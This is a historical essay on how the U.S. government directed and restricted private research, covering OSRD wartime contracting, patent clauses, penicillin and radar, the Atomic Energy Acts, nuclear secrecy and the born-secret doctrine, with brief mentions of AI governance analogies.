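The original act still applies in a declared war, and the U.S. Code (2023) still has sections on the Custodian and on licenses under enemy-owned patents. But Congress has not declared war since 1942. In 1977 it created a peacetime substitute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which a president can use only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

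Congress left out several powers that presidents had used under the old act, including vesting (taking ownership of property) and control over purely domestic transactions. The president now mostly has the power to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so that the owner keeps the title but cannot sell or use the property without permission. If a foreign company owned a chemical laboratory in New Jersey, the president could freeze the laboratory's shares and forbid Americans to deal with it, but he could not hand its patents to a competitor. If Americans owned all of the laboratory and it had no foreign business, he would have little to freeze.

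Congress restored a narrow form of vesting in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, the president may confiscate the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines took part or helped. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government money that had been frozen in American banks since 1990.

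Since 1988 the act has also not allowed the president to ban the import or export of "informational materials," such as books, films and recordings, and in 1994 Congress extended this exemption to any format or medium. It does not cover exports that the government controls to stop the spread of weapons, or disclosures that the espionage laws forbid. The exemption can matter a great deal for anything sent as a file. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the videos its users share were probably informational materials.

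## How did the Office of Scientific Research and Development direct private science in the Second World War?

In the summer of 1940, a group of American scientists wanted weapons that nobody had invented yet, which the government could not get by seizing patents. They believed university and company laboratories could invent them if the government paid. Apart from agriculture, the federal government had funded almost no outside research, and many academics feared they would lose their freedom if they accepted public money.

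Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took the plan to President Roosevelt on June 12, 1940. Fifteen days later Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) with Bush as chairman. Its other civilian members were Karl Compton, the president of MIT; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Frank Jewett, who headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs; Richard Tolman, a physicist at Caltech; and Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents, whose office would soon resume issuing secrecy orders. The Army and the Navy each sent one representative. The committee decided at the start to hire outside laboratories instead of building its own.

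The NDRC could pay for research but not for turning the results into usable equipment, and it didn't cover medicine. Prologue Magazine, the National Archives' journal, gives these gaps as the reasons for Executive Order 8807, which created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on June 28, 1941. Bush became its director, the NDRC became its weapons branch, and a new Committee on Medical Research handled medicine.

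### Who chose the problems

Civilian scientists ran the OSRD at every level, though they worked closely with officers. Ideas for weapons could come from the OSRD's own staff, the armed services or an Allied government. Bush later wrote that most of the good ones came from sections where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. His first condition for any project was that it would help win the current war, so he preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets, which he thought would matter in a later war.

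The medical committee, by contrast, mostly waited for laboratories to propose projects. More than thirty expert panels of the National Research Council gave each application a letter grade, and the committee usually followed their advice. This kind of peer review was new to medical funding.

Roosevelt first paid for the work from his own discretionary budget, and Congress took over the funding in 1941. Bush could also go straight to the president if another agency obstructed him.

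### How a contract worked

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe the contract, which had little precedent in American government. On the weapons side it went through these steps:

1. A section of specialists wrote a proposal with a plan, a list of possible contractors, an expected cost and an expected duration. It looked for laboratories that already had the people and equipment, using a directory of university facilities that staff called "the Bible."
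2. The committee voted at its weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision. He could approve an urgent request on the spot.
3. The OSRD sent the laboratory a letter of intent. Work usually began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.
4. The contract stated the problem in general terms and set a date for a final report. It did not dictate a method or promise a working device.
5. The OSRD reimbursed the laboratory's costs and added an allowance for overhead, such as buildings and administration. The rate was 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. Firms worked at cost, without a profit on the research.
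6. A contract ran for a short period, such as six months, on the informal understanding that the OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Before the final settlement, the contractor had to report every invention.

Short contracts allowed Bush's staff to drop a failing project by letting its contract run out. They also made it easier to start a doubtful project, because the commitment was small.

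Each contract had a security classification, and weapons divisions could share information with one another only as much as their work required. Medical researchers could share more freely, and their committee circulated non-confidential progress reports. The atomic fission work was the most secret, and the Patent Office put most of the resulting patent applications under secrecy orders.

The OSRD also helped contractors keep their staff and find materials. After Congress passed a draft law on September 16, 1940, the OSRD set up an office to handle draft deferments for its own employees and those of its contractors. It ranked its projects to decide which should get scarce scientists and materials first, and put radar, fission and penicillin near the top.

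### The two patent clauses

Patents caused the hardest bargaining. The NDRC's first contracts gave the government sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign.

Suppose a radio company has spent ten years and its own money improving a type of vacuum tube. The NDRC asks it to adapt the tube for radar, and its engineers improve it further. Under the original terms, known as the short-form clause, the government could take the patent on that improvement, license it to the company's main rival and refuse a license to the company itself. The company would have lent its best engineers at cost and been shut out of its own field.

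After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second version, the long-form clause. It gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a permanent, royalty-free license for military and defense purposes. The radio company could keep its rival out of the civilian market, but not out of military work. If the company chose not to file, the government could, and the company would get a free license. The NDRC had wanted the government's license to cover every government use, but the firms refused.

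Firms preferred the long form of the patent clause. The government used the short form where it had supplied much of the equipment and staff, as at the big university laboratories, and for most medical research, where custom discouraged patenting anyway. Early fission contracts used the long form. When a bomb began to look possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the patents for the government, and all the contractors agreed to switch to the short form retroactively.

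In malaria research, many drug companies never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the short-form patent clause. Instead, they let the government test their compounds in confidence. This led to repeated quarrels because Bush wanted the results shared more widely.

### Where the money went

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, transcribed the OSRD's contract records and found 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. Their earlier paper gives a figure of over 2,500 contracts. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third, and totaled more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

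Ten universities received 61.5 percent of the money and ten firms another 12.5 percent. MIT alone received $106.8 million, or 23.1 percent, followed by Caltech with 16.6 percent and Harvard with 6.3 percent. These three universities, which together received 46 percent, were the home institutions of NDRC founding members Compton, Tolman and Conant, respectively. The largest industrial contractor was Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone system that included Jewett's Bell Labs.

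This doesn't prove favoritism. The committee, which had expected criticism on this point, said it chose laboratories for speed and quality, and nearly all of MIT's and Caltech's money went to a central radar laboratory and a central rocket laboratory. But the people choosing the contractors knew some laboratories much better than others.

### Penicillin: rivals share their results

In 1941 Howard Florey, whose Oxford laboratory had purified penicillin two years earlier, came to the United States to find someone who could make enough of it for human tests. A.N. Richards, the pharmacologist who chaired the OSRD's medical committee, promised to help, although many people doubted that large-scale production was possible.

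Penicillin was hard to manufacture because the mold it came from produced only tiny amounts. A Department of Agriculture laboratory worked on raising the yield, and late in 1941 Richards' committee brought in Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to work on production. The firms were reluctant, and they had to spend their own money. The committee showed them evidence that the drug worked, passed information among them and helped them get equipment. It also negotiated waivers so that rivals could cooperate without attracting antitrust scrutiny.

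The firms probably found sharing easier because penicillin was already known, so nobody could patent the molecule itself, only ways of making it.

They also pooled the testing. The companies supplied what little they had to the medical committee, free at first and later at cost. A panel of the National Research Council sent it to hospitals without charge in exchange for a detailed report from the doctors on each case. The panel collected reports on more than 10,000 patients.

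Another agency, the War Production Board, which controlled the supply of scarce materials, then took the lead. It recruited 20 firms and gave them materials, technical advice and some money, while a government corporation helped to build plants. A patient needed about a million units, so the monthly output figures convert easily into patients:

| Date | Units per month | Patients that would treat |
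|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The figure for December 1943 is probably misdated. Gross and Sampat take it from the OSRD's official history, but they also write that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians, and 425 patients' worth a month could not have been enough. The rise from 1942 to 1945 is not in doubt. Over the whole program, the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

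The OSRD's part in this success was limited. Its medical committee persuaded the firms, pooled their knowledge and organized the trials, but the War Production Board oversaw the expansion.

The OSRD's medical committee also sponsored research on synthetic penicillin, which failed during the war. Nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part. Several of the firms were already working on the problem, so they signed token contracts that paid them nothing but made it easier to exchange information and patent licenses. The contracts also let the OSRD force participants to license their patents to one another for a reasonable royalty. The chemistry proved harder than expected, and the program ended once the mold method worked. The program may even have delayed production, because a cheap synthetic drug could have made a firm's expensive new fermentation plant worthless.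 The wartime chemistry did help researchers develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

### Radar and the proximity fuze

Physicists understood the principles of radar before the war, and Army and Navy laboratories had built early sets. But they lacked a strong source of microwaves, the short radio waves that make precise radar possible. A British mission brought one, the cavity magnetron, to the United States in the fall of 1940.

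The NDRC set up a laboratory at MIT and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Work began on November 10, 1940, months before MIT had a final contract. By January 1941 the researchers were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. By 1943 the researchers had largely solved the core technical problems, and most of the effort moved to engineering and production. The staff grew from about 20 to nearly 4,000.

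The researchers had expected to hand prototypes to manufacturers and leave production to them. That didn't work, because few companies had made anything similar, and those few were busy with other war orders. Instead, manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device before planning its production. Scientists also went to military bases to train operators and work out tactics. American dye makers had lacked this kind of direct teaching when they tried to work from German patents in the 1920s.

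Manufacturers gained mainly from selling equipment. The OSRD spent about $100 million on the MIT laboratory, but by 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment. A company that did research at cost might reasonably hope for production orders later, and the OSRD sometimes chose contractors with that in mind.

The proximity fuze put a tiny radio in an artillery shell so that the shell would explode near an aircraft. Its glass vacuum tubes had to survive the firing of the gun and still work precisely. In a foreword to the official history, Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), Bush recalls that the idea looked absurd. British scientists had started on it but left the electronic version to the Americans. The OSRD spent $26.4 million on the fuze, and a new Johns Hopkins laboratory did the main work. Allied forces used the shells by the millions, including against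 Japanese suicide planes.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the OSRD, thought that no conventional military channel would have produced the proximity fuze, partly because temporary officials can take chances that permanent ones can't. He was hardly a neutral witness, and much of what historians know about the OSRD comes from people who worked there. But the fuze shows that the OSRD was willing to fund an idea that would probably fail.

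### Consent and compulsion

The OSRD itself could only offer contracts, which companies could refuse. When several did, the NDRC rewrote its patent terms. The penicillin manufacturers invested their own money, and the firms working on malaria took part without signing contracts. Even the fission contractors agreed to give up their patent rights, though refusing the president during a war would have been hard.

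Other agencies supplied the compulsion. The draft could take a young physicist out of his laboratory, so a project that might win him a deferment was attractive. Materials were short, and a firm doing work that officials had ranked highly could get steel or equipment that other firms couldn't. A researcher who published an invention that was under a secrecy order risked prison. Some patients had the least choice, because the medical committee's contractors tested drugs on prisoners and people in institutions, which would not be allowed today.

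Patriotism also helped the OSRD recruit scientists. The United States drafted more than 10 million men, so almost every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists had already taken part in OSRD work. It's hard to know how many would have joined for a less popular cause.

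### Did the spending change invention after the war?

Gross and Sampat tested this by dividing American patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters. A cluster is one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. They measured how much of each cluster's wartime work the OSRD had funded:

OSRD rate = OSRD-funded patents filed in 1941–1948 ÷ all patents filed in 1941–1948

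In Middlesex communications, the OSRD rate was 45.5 percent. The study then estimated, for each year, how patenting varied with the OSRD rate, after removing fixed differences between clusters and changes that affected all clusters equally. Before 1940, clusters that would later have high and low rates grew at the same pace. They diverged during the war, and the gap narrowed briefly when the war ended, then widened for two decades.

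The estimates imply that doubling a cluster's OSRD rate raised its patenting by 20 percent by 1960 and 30 percent by 1970, but these figures are probably a little high. The equation uses logarithms on both sides, and Gross and Sampat's tables present the coefficient as the percentage gain from doubling. A coefficient of 0.30 means that doubling the rate multiplies patents by 2^0.30, or about 1.23. If the headline figures follow the same convention as the tables, the gains are closer to 15 and 23 percent, which is still large for a program that lasted about five years.

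Most of the growth came from new activity rather than from patents that cited OSRD patents or patents by OSRD contractors. The effect was about as large in clusters that later received little government research money as in those that received a lot. Firms moved into the favored clusters from other places and fields, and new firms started there. Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime money gave these places a critical mass of skilled people and companies, which then attracted more.

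Some of Middlesex's gain may have come at the expense of other places. Clusters with low OSRD rates declined after the war, which suggests that some inventors and firms moved their work. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their local comparison measures the widening gap between places, not the total gain. To estimate the total, they compared countries and found that postwar patenting in the fields with the most OSRD money rose over 50 percent more, relative to other fields, in the United States than in Britain and France.

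### Three objections

Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, complained during the war that the OSRD gave its money to big business and a few universities, and let many of them keep the patents. He thought this was unfair and slowed technology down. Bush's side replied that there was no time to train new laboratories. When someone suggested splitting up the MIT radar laboratory, the NDRC decided that this would make the work less efficient and harder to keep secret. The later evidence supports Kilgore on who benefited, since the long-run gains came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s. It doesn't show whether spreading the money more widely would have delayed radar.

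Critics of the wartime model can also point to the basic research that scientists put off. Patent counts don't measure what the physicists at MIT would have discovered in their old jobs. The OSRD mostly applied what was already known, though it made an exception for fission because the possible gain was so large. Conant argued that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Bush accepted that the war had drawn on a stock of knowledge, and in his 1945 report, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, he asked the government to fund basic science in peacetime to replenish it.

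The hardest objection to answer is that the OSRD chose technologies, most obviously radar, that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that officials chose projects for their immediate military use, not their commercial future, and that some, like synthetic penicillin, failed. They also stress that favored clusters weren't growing unusually fast before 1940, but a technology can be ready to take off before its patents start to rise. The comparison with Britain and France is better evidence, because a technology that was ready to take off should have grown there too. That comparison is imperfect, though, because France had spent four years under occupation and both countries were rebuilding. The OSRD probably sped up the growth of electronics, but how much is uncertain.

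### How the office closed

Bush never meant the OSRD to be permanent. He wanted the government to keep funding science, but he and his allies distrusted government direction of research in peacetime, and he warned in his 1945 report against keeping wartime methods after the war. The scientists also wanted to return to their universities.

It was difficult to decide what should replace the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The Postwar Organization of Science* (National Academies Press), no contractor worried more about the OSRD's demobilization than the National Academy of Sciences. Time reported that before the war ended, the Army and Navy had the academy's president choose a board of 40 scientists, half of them military, to continue weapons research until Congress created a permanent agency.

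Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. Kilgore wanted a foundation that would spread its money widely, work on social and economic problems and own the resulting patents. Bush wanted it to be run by scientists and to concentrate on basic research, while President Truman insisted on appointing its director. During the argument, the OSRD's remaining contracts went to the Navy's research office and the new Atomic Energy Commission, and the National Institutes of Health took over the medical work. When the foundation opened, it was small, and larger agencies were already funding research.

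According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, the OSRD formally closed on December 31, 1947, more than two years after Japan surrendered. Some of its successors kept its patent terms and overhead payments, and federal money continued to go mainly to the places and institutions that were best at winning it.

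## How did the Atomic Energy Act take nuclear research out of private hands, and let some of it back?

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, took over some of the OSRD's last contracts. While the OSRD could only offer laboratories money, the Commission owned the material that bombs are made from, and anyone who kept some without its permission could go to prison. Physicists had begun nuclear secrecy themselves in 1939, when they had no legal power over anybody.

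### The physicists' agreement

In the winter of 1938–39, scientists in Europe found that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might produce power or an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep one of his patents secret. He now wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission.

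Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request with "Nuts!" On February 2, 1939, Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

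Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands that same week. Szilard and his friends then persuaded Fermi to hold back the Columbia group's papers, and on March 31 they cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan.

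The French refused, replying that the plan was reasonable but too late because an American press release had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard answered the next day that this work concerned a harmless side effect and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate, but the French still decided to publish. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they thought private copies would reach Germany anyway.

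On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. But the pact could have hidden only the details, because the possibility of a terribly destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939, as Badash (1986) found from American press coverage.

Szilard's second attempt worked better. In February 1940 he withheld a paper he had written on reactors and asked a government committee on uranium to help, suggesting extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral told the scientists they could censor themselves if they liked. That spring Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, persuaded the National Research Council to set up a review committee, and he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative.

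Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the bomb project. When an editor was unsure whether a paper should appear, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small group of physicists and told the editor their decision. Withheld papers were to be published later with their original date. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful.

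It probably succeeded where the 1939 plan had failed because France was collapsing and few American physicists still doubted the danger. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*. Soon most of the possible authors had joined secret war work, leaving the committee almost nothing to review.

### What the silence hid and what it gave away

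In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that ordinary carbon would work in a reactor, and a senior Columbia physicist finally asked Fermi to keep the measurement quiet. German physicists got their own measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but secrecy only left a German mistake uncorrected, and Germany never built the industry that a bomb required.

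Withholding nuclear research from publication also gave a clue to the secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's short biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. But Soviet spies had reported the British project from London in September 1941, so the missing articles probably confirmed what the Soviet government had already heard.

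Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts as a precedent for AI policy, judged them a limited or ambiguous success. The efforts probably did prepare physicists to accept official censorship.

### Private firms in a government project

Government money came slowly. The first uranium contract under the National Defense Research Committee gave Columbia $40,000 in November 1940. A year later there were sixteen projects totaling about $300,000, including one at a Standard Oil company. The Army took over in June 1942 with what became the Manhattan Project.

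The Army paid for the plants and hired companies to run them. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium works in Washington State for a fee of one dollar. Secrecy rules, which had previously applied to soldiers and officials, now covered many employees at private companies and universities (Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*). Each person could learn only what his own job required. Quist notes that this rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a plant in Tennessee.

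By 1945, private firms had done much of the work, but the government owned the factories, the product and most of the patents. Congress had to decide whether to keep this arrangement in peacetime.

### What the 1946 Act took

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only technical information. But the drafters found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 news arrived of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. The final law, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), controlled nearly all nuclear information.

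The Act made the Commission the owner of all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced in future. Previous owners got compensation. A laboratory could borrow material for research, but never enough for a weapon. Ordinary uranium could stay in private hands, but once it was mined, nobody could sell, deliver or export more than trivial amounts without a license.

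The Act also banned private production of fissionable material. The Commission had to own every plant that could make it, except research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Firms that wanted to use nuclear energy for industry needed a license, and the Commission could not issue one until it had reported to Congress on that use and waited ninety days.

The patent rules depended on what an invention was for:

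- If it was useful only for making fissionable material or for weapons, no one could patent it. The Act revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation.
- If it had other uses as well, the owner could hold a patent but could not enforce it against those two uses. The inventor of a pump that worked in both a dairy and a uranium plant could sue a dairy that copied it, but not the Commission.
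- If it was needed for civilian nuclear energy, the Commission could open the patent to every licensee in return for a reasonable royalty.

No patent could block nuclear research, which must have helped some laboratories. Inventors had to report weapon and production inventions to the Commission within sixty days unless they applied for a patent. An owner who thought the compensation too low received half of the offer and could sue for more. The later Invention Secrecy Act was less harsh, allowing such owners up to 75 percent of the offer.

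The Act created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, whether a government employee or a private inventor had made the discovery. People working under Commission contracts could not see it until the FBI had investigated them. Disclosing it with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. Someone who intended to harm the country could be executed if the jury recommended it. Unauthorized possession of fissionable material carried up to five years, or execution on the same terms if the person intended to harm the country.

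The Act still allowed some private research. It directed the Commission to support outside laboratories and to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research". Commission research contracts could not restrict publication further than the law already did.

### Why the material mattered

Suppose a chemist in 1948, working with her own money, thinks she has a better way to enrich uranium. She can buy a useful amount of uranium only from a seller with a license to deliver it. Inspectors can visit her laboratory, and the Atomic Energy Commission must inspect it often if she produces any fissionable material. The government owns that material as soon as she produces it. If she outgrows her laboratory, she needs a factory, which is hard to hide and which she is not allowed to own.

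Now suppose she only writes the method in a notebook and lends it to a friend, so no one has shipped anything and no supplier has a record. Prosecutors must prove what she intended or had reason to believe to convict her of disclosure, and the Attorney General must personally direct the case. They need to show only that she knowingly broke the rule to convict her of keeping the material.

The nuclear monopoly was enforceable inside the United States mainly because the Act's property rules covered fissile material, which nobody could make without uranium and a great deal of equipment. The secrecy rules, by contrast, had to cover ideas that any competent physicist might have. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes a similar distinction between atomic research, which needed discoveries that were mostly already public, and atomic weapons, which needed infrastructure.

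But uranium was less scarce than officials thought. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that few people had looked for it before the war because it had little use beyond yellow pigment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 percent of the known world supply, but prospectors soon found much more. A government that relies on a material's scarcity has to consider how long that scarcity will last.

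### What the monopoly cost firms

Firms could still earn money as contractors. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* claimed that its program probably relied on contracts with private industry more than any other in the government. But contractors worked in government plants, accepted frequent inspection, and could not build reactors for their own customers. Without clearance, their engineers could not read the research they needed to judge whether nuclear power was worth the money.

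Meanwhile, other countries moved ahead with civilian power. A small Soviet station sent electricity to the grid in June 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up. Secrecy clearly had not secured an American lead in the industry it was supposed to protect. This doesn't prove that the monopoly held America back, because Calder Hall was built mainly to make plutonium for weapons, and American utilities had cheap coal.

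### What the 1954 Act gave back

By 1954 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. That August, Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build, own and run reactors under Commission licenses. The Commission issued one kind of license for commercial plants and another for research and medical therapy. For years it licensed power reactors as research projects, because it had not yet found that nuclear power was commercially practical.

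Companies also needed information, and the new access permits let their cleared employees read secret reports relevant to civilian work and visit Atomic Energy Commission sites. The Commission later reported growing numbers of license applications and requests for classified information, while it continued to make information about peaceful uses public.

Inventors could again patent methods of producing nuclear material, which the 1946 Act had banned. But for several years the Commission could make the owners of important patents license them to others, so that the wartime contractors could not use their head start to shut out newcomers. Inventions made under Commission contracts normally belonged to the Commission.

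The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* still kept weapons a government monopoly, barred patents on inventions useful only in weapons, and made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data. The government also still owned all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, so a utility could own its reactor but had to lease the enriched uranium inside it. Congress did not allow private ownership of the fuel until 1964.

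Companies were slow to use this permission. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised government money above what private insurance paid. The first large power reactor built with private money opened near Chicago in 1960.

### How long did secrecy delay the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Gordin collected the forecasts that Americans had made:

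| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11–16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | about the end of 1947 | nearly 2 years early |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | 4 years late |

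People with more access to secrets tended to make worse guesses about when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves, unlike most other forecasters, knew about the uranium monopoly, which helps explain his long estimates. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since shortages of uranium and heavy industry did slow the Soviet project most. But Groves underestimated what Stalin would do to overcome them. Stalin took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe and starved the civilian economy to build the bomb. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books.

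Soviet scientists thought of a bomb without help from spies. Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged the defense minister to organize military work on atomic energy in February 1941 (Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The government did little until intelligence showed that Britain and the United States were making a massive effort, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. So the spies first gave the government a reason to believe its own physicists.

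Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later gave the Soviet Union key information about the plutonium bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995)). Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, then followed the American route. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. If so, the Soviets would have had a bomb in about 1951 without them. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz predicted that year without knowing about the spying, though the match may be a coincidence.

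Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can calculate how much time spying saved the Soviets, because their scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. He also points out that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the fissile material, which the Soviets had to work out mostly on their own. If the plants were the main delay, knowing the bomb's design early would have saved little time.

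Many scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, which Hiroshima had given away. Wellerstein answers that better-informed generals never expected secrecy to keep the bomb from others forever. They wanted to make it slower and more expensive to get, so even a delay of a year or two counted as a success.

### The British test, and the price an ally paid

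British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain's 1941 review of the bomb's prospects had helped convince Vannevar Bush that the work deserved more money. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue cooperating after the war, but few members of Congress knew this when they passed the 1946 Act. The Act prohibited exchanges with any other nation on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, and its rules on Restricted Data barred exchanges on weapons work.

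The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. The program took almost six years, longer than the Soviet crash program, even though several of its leading scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain was poorer than the United States and spent much less, so the comparison is rough. But it supports Wellerstein's view that a lack of plants and material slowed bomb programs more than a lack of knowledge did.

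American secrecy therefore made an ally repeat expensive work without preventing it from getting the bomb. It also made the British repeat some civilian research, since their engineers had to design reactors without American data. In 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, qualified.

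## Could the state classify what private researchers discovered on their own?

British engineers could repeat American nuclear work because American law did not apply in Britain. Inside the United States, the Atomic Energy Act covered even what a researcher worked out alone, with her own money and from published sources. No other American secrecy law was as broad, since the government can issue a secrecy order on an invention only after someone applies for a patent.

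### Two kinds of secret

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them. In 1951 President Truman issued an executive order that extended the military's classification system to civilian agencies, and later presidents replaced it with their own orders. An authorized official decides that a piece of information meets the current order's criteria and marks it top secret, secret or confidential.

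Classification by executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News. Under President Carter's 1978 order, officials could not classify the results of private research unless the researcher had used secrets that the government had shown him, or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in the product.

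By contrast, a new discovery can be Restricted Data without anyone deciding that it is. The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material and on using that material for energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. A discovery that fits this definition is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Quist writes that the government has no power to put information into the category, only to take it out. This is the born-secret doctrine, which officials usually call "born classified". The Act describes how to declassify Restricted Data but never calls it classified.

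Secrecy News gave the example of a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

Quist notes that the Atomic Energy Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without authorization, but does not forbid generating it. He thinks an inventor who lacked a security clearance might not be allowed to keep her own discovery. But Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that no law banned mere possession, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The committee concluded that the government also could not make private citizens submit their work for review before publishing it.

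The usual justification is that nuclear weapons are uniquely dangerous. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes the idea that the threat is so singular that keeping it secret requires a special legal construction.

### Centrifuges: a request was enough

The government first restrained private authors and firms by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

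In the 1960s four companies with permits to see the Commission's secret reports were doing private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In the mid or late 1960s the Commission asked them to stop, and Quist reports that they did.

Stopping the work went further than the born-secret doctrine, which only limits disclosure. The companies probably complied because they depended on the Commission for information and would have needed its license to build a plant.

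The Commission could not stop the same research in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Commission had worried that American secrecy would be pointless if Dutch or West German centrifuges stayed unclassified. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter led an effort to persuade allies to classify them too. Leaks from those talks contributed to a front-page story in The New York Times that October, which the archive says made the technology's potential better known around the world. The American companies' restraint did not prevent A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, from taking centrifuge designs home for Pakistan's bomb program in the 1970s.

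### KMS Fusion: civilian research that resembled weapons research

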